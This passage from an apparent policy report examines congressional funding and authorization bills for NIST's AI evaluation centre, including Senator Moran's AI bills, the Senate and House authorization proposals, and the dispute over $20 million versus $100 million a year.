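Neither chamber's FY2027 amount for the AI centre has been established. The centre is still working, and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on the centre's draft practices for evaluating "uplift", meaning how much an AI system adds to what a person could do without it.

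### The December deadline and the new majorities

FY2027 began on 1 October 2026 without a CJS law, and a stopgap is funding the agencies until 11 December. Congress could finish the bill by then or extend the stopgap into January, when Democrats take control of both chambers.

A short extension would change little for the centre. A full-year stopgap could have a larger effect on NIST's headline budget, because Congress might drop the earmarks as it did in FY2025. The STRS account would then fall by about a third, to around $845 million, but the money for NIST's own research would change little. The laboratories would get about $120 million more than under the House bill, much as they did in 2025. The centre would still have no new money and no guaranteed minimum.

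The change of control should also make the ranking members of both subcommittees their chairs. Van Hollen is next in line to chair the Senate panel and Meng the House panel. Moran and Rogers would become the ranking members if they keep their places. The parties will settle those assignments in the new Congress. Shaheen did not seek another term and will not return to the Senate.

If the FY2027 talks run past the new year, Van Hollen and Meng could lead them, starting from bills that Moran and Rogers wrote. They would still need Trump's signature and enough Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate. The first CJS bills they could draft themselves would be for FY2028.

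## Has Moran sponsored legislation to authorize federal AI work?

Moran has introduced at least three bills that would create federal AI programmes or duties. None would authorize CAISI, and none appears to have passed. Four other senators introduced the Senate bill that would authorize the centre.

Moran is unusually well placed to write such bills because he chairs the subcommittee that funds NIST and sits on the Senate Commerce Committee, which writes NIST's authorizations. He could vote to create an AI programme in one committee and then write its funding in the other. Some other senators belong to both the full Appropriations and Commerce committees, but *AI’ve Got a Plan* (2026), the Commerce Committee's record of a September 2025 hearing, lists neither Shaheen nor Van Hollen among that committee's members.

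### Moran's three AI bills

The oldest is the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3205* (2023), which Moran introduced with Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, on 2 November 2023. The bill would have required federal agencies to use the voluntary framework that NIST had published that January for finding and reducing the risks of AI systems. The Office of Management and Budget would have told agencies how to build the framework into their own risk management. NIST's director would also have issued guidance, according to AGORA's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023*, an entry in a database of AI laws.

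Moran argued that private companies were already using NIST's "sensible guidelines" and that the government should too (Ripon Advance, *Moran’s bipartisan bill sets AI risk management guidelines for federal agencies*). Sen. Mark Warner's office said agencies needed a way to verify the AI systems they use. The think tank R Street thought the bill could make the government's AI safer and more secure (*Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act of 2023/2024*, 2024).

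Of the three, this bill had the most to do with NIST. It would have given NIST's advice much more weight inside government, though it dealt with how agencies use AI rather than with testing the most advanced models. The Senate referred it to the Homeland Security Committee, so Moran's seat on Commerce did little to help it. A House version, H.R. 6936, went to two committees. Both bills expired when that Congress ended in January 2025, and Moran does not appear to have reintroduced his.

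Moran introduced the other two with Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee. The NSF AI Education Act would have the National Science Foundation award scholarships for studying AI, including its use in farming and manufacturing. The bill also provides for at least five AI centres at community colleges and vocational schools, and competitions to find ways of teaching AI to a million workers by 2030, according to Moran's office in *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster AI Education & Career Development*. The Department of Agriculture would give grants for AI research and training through land-grant universities, the state institutions Congress endowed to teach farming and engineering. The office's summary mentions no role for NIST. Moran's subcommittee would still control much of the money, because it also funds the National Science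 Foundation.

The Small Business Artificial Intelligence Training Act is a little more closely connected to NIST, because NIST's parent, the Commerce Department, would write AI training materials with the Small Business Administration and update them at least every two years. The department could also make grants to organisations that deliver the training, and at least a quarter of the money would go towards small businesses in rural or underserved areas. In *Sens. Moran, Cantwell Introduce Legislation to Help Small Businesses Leverage AI Tools*, Moran's office pointed out that NIST already gives small companies technical help, but its summary of the bill assigns the new work to the department. Neither bill's announcement gives a dollar amount.

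All three bills are about using AI well or learning to use it. They include very little of Moran's views on catastrophic risk, which appear in the committee report he wrote as an appropriator.

(A different Moran is also active on AI. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI bill in June 2026 and co-chairs a new House caucus on AI safety, as Smalley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*.)

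### The Senate bill to authorize CAISI

Moran was not an original sponsor of the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*. Todd Young and Cantwell, two of the senators who had asked for the institute's first $10 million, introduced it on 26 February 2026 with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat. Moran's absence may only reflect how the Commerce Committee divides its work, since Young, Blackburn and Hickenlooper all sit on its science subcommittee and Moran doesn't.

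The Commerce Committee approved an earlier version by voice vote in 2024, MeriTalk reported, so no tally shows how Moran voted. The sponsors then adapted the bill to the new administration. Sen. Todd Young's office said in *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (2026) that the new text reflected Trump's AI Action Plan and the department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the centre.

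Under the bill, NIST's director would have 90 days to establish the centre. Its mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI systems. The bill lists 17 functions, including:

- assessing AI systems, using public information or whatever companies volunteer
- supporting red-teaming, and building test environments with allied countries
- checking whether existing evaluations work
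- examining safeguards against the use of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats
- developing ways to detect and label AI-generated content.

Some of the 17 have little to do with testing. The centre would keep a list of occupations that need AI training, study weak points in the chip supply chain and look at how the government could use AI against fraud. The 17 do not include evaluating Chinese models, although House appropriators had made that the centre's main task in 2025. The bill does bar organisations controlled by the Chinese government, or by a few other governments, from using the centre's resources.

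The centre would gain no enforcement power, and information that companies gave it in confidence would be exempt from freedom of information requests. A separate section would have NIST and the Department of Energy run joint testing programmes for seven years, with priority for dangers such as AI systems that can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The section that creates the centre includes no dollar amount.

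### The House bills

Jay Obernolte's bill, which the House Science Committee approved unanimously in June, does specify an amount for the centre. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

This text is closer to what the House appropriators wanted. The centre would compare American AI systems with those of foreign adversaries and look for security flaws in both. Companies could sign voluntary agreements for evaluations, classified if necessary, covering cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The centre could not regulate anyone, and federal, state and local governments could not use information a company supplied to regulate its related activities.

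One provision would require the commerce secretary to report the centre's budget every year to the House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee, which would help settle how much of NIST's money reaches the centre. As a member of Senate Commerce, Moran would see the figure even if NIST's spending plans gave his own subcommittee little information.

Obernolte was working on a much larger bill at the same time. In early June, he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). It copies all 17 functions from the Senate bill nearly word for word and adds some major new ones. The centre would license private auditors to check whether the largest AI developers were managing catastrophic risks, review the audits and refer violations to the attorney general. Developers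 would also have to report critical safety incidents to the centre. In exchange, the draft would stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models, as FedScoop reported in *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

The draft's workforce section overlaps with Moran and Cantwell's education bill. Both include provisions on AI scholarships, AI centres at community colleges and research on AI in education.

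| | Future of AI Innovation Act (Senate) | AI Security and Innovation Act (House Science) | Great American AI Act (House draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the centre | No amount in the section creating it | $20 million a year, FY2027–2032 | $100 million a year, FY2027–2029, plus fees |
| Location | NIST | NIST | Commerce Department |
| Oversight of AI companies | Voluntary | Voluntary | Licenses auditors and refers violations |
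| Limit on specially paid technical experts | Not in the section creating the centre | 15 | None |
| Authorization ends | No end date for the centre | After 5 years | After 3 years |

The draft does not require the centre to be part of NIST. The Science Committee's bill would put it there but lets the commerce secretary study moving it elsewhere in the department. If it moved, its money would probably no longer come from the STRS account, though the CJS subcommittees would still decide the amount.

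### $20 million or $100 million a year

Obernolte thought the $20 million in his own bill was "insufficient". At the committee's June meeting he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, arguing that the smaller sum would not cover the centre's responsibilities, but then withdrew it. Roll Call quoted him conceding that it was "not possible right now to know exactly how much money is required". He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 technical experts, whom the centre could pay as much as the vice president earns.

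Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the committee, also supported more than $20 million. He wanted to authorize the centre in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill", and he promised to work on the amount before the bill went further. So the case for $20 million was mostly tactical. A modest figure could get through committee without a dispute, and $20 million was already twice the $10 million ceiling for FY2026.

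The case for $100 million is stronger on the merits, but the draft act's figure is not an estimate of what voluntary testing costs, because it would also pay for licensing auditors and handling reports from developers. Obernolte asked for the same sum for a smaller job in his amendment. But the Associated Press's comparison with Britain implies that the British institute has around $80 million a year, which makes $100 million look less extravagant for a centre that is supposed to test the world's most advanced models.

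Appropriators would have to find the money. NIST has about $845 million for its own research this year. The centre would take 2.4 percent of that at $20 million and nearly 12 percent at $100 million, or almost 14 percent of the smaller research budget in the House's FY2027 bill. Unless the research budget grew, spending $100 million on the centre would mean substantial cuts to NIST's other laboratories.

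### What has happened since June

Obernolte then introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with Trahan, Florida Republican Scott Franklin and others, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, described it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft. It would require developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent audits and report incidents.

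The Senate bill seems to have stalled. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Executive Session 25* (2026) lists ten bills on the agenda for the committee's 16 September meeting, and this bill is not among them.

By October, Cantwell wanted to go further than the bill she sponsored in February. She published a framework under which NIST would set standards for the most advanced models, and government and outside testers would test those models continuously. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quoted a committee aide as saying penalties could be civil or criminal. The framework has no legislative text yet. John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, was working on a separate AI bill without her.

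Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that has not become law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends. Cantwell could be chairing the Commerce Committee by then. If she pursues mandatory standards, the centre would need far more staff than under any of the bills for voluntary standards, so the old dispute over $20 million may not matter much.

### Would authorization bring the centre more money?

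An authorization alone would probably not change the centre's funding. The subcommittees have funded the centre without one, and elsewhere they have provided much less than was authorized. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation in FY2024, but the CJS law for that year provided about $9.1 billion.

Authorizing a specific amount could still help the centre's supporters, who asked for no specific sum in 2026. An authorization of $20 million or $100 million would give them a current figure that Congress had approved.

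An authorized level could also limit the centre's funding. House rules allow members to object on the floor to spending above that level. The House usually waives the rule for spending bills, and the centre's amount has so far appeared in reports and joint statements, where the rule has little force. But an appropriator who wanted to spend less could cite $20 million as the most Congress had approved, so Babin has good reason to get the number right.

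The larger effect would be to limit NIST's freedom to neglect the centre, which the FY2026 ceiling did not restrict. A law stating that the centre "shall" exist and carry out certain duties would require NIST to spend something on it, but would not specify how well NIST must staff it.

Only the Great American AI Act would let the centre raise money without going through Moran's subcommittee or its House counterpart. The centre could charge fees to the auditors it licensed and to AI developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, and spend the proceeds "without further appropriation". The fees could not exceed the cost of the centre's work, but it could still collect them if Congress passed another stopgap funding bill.
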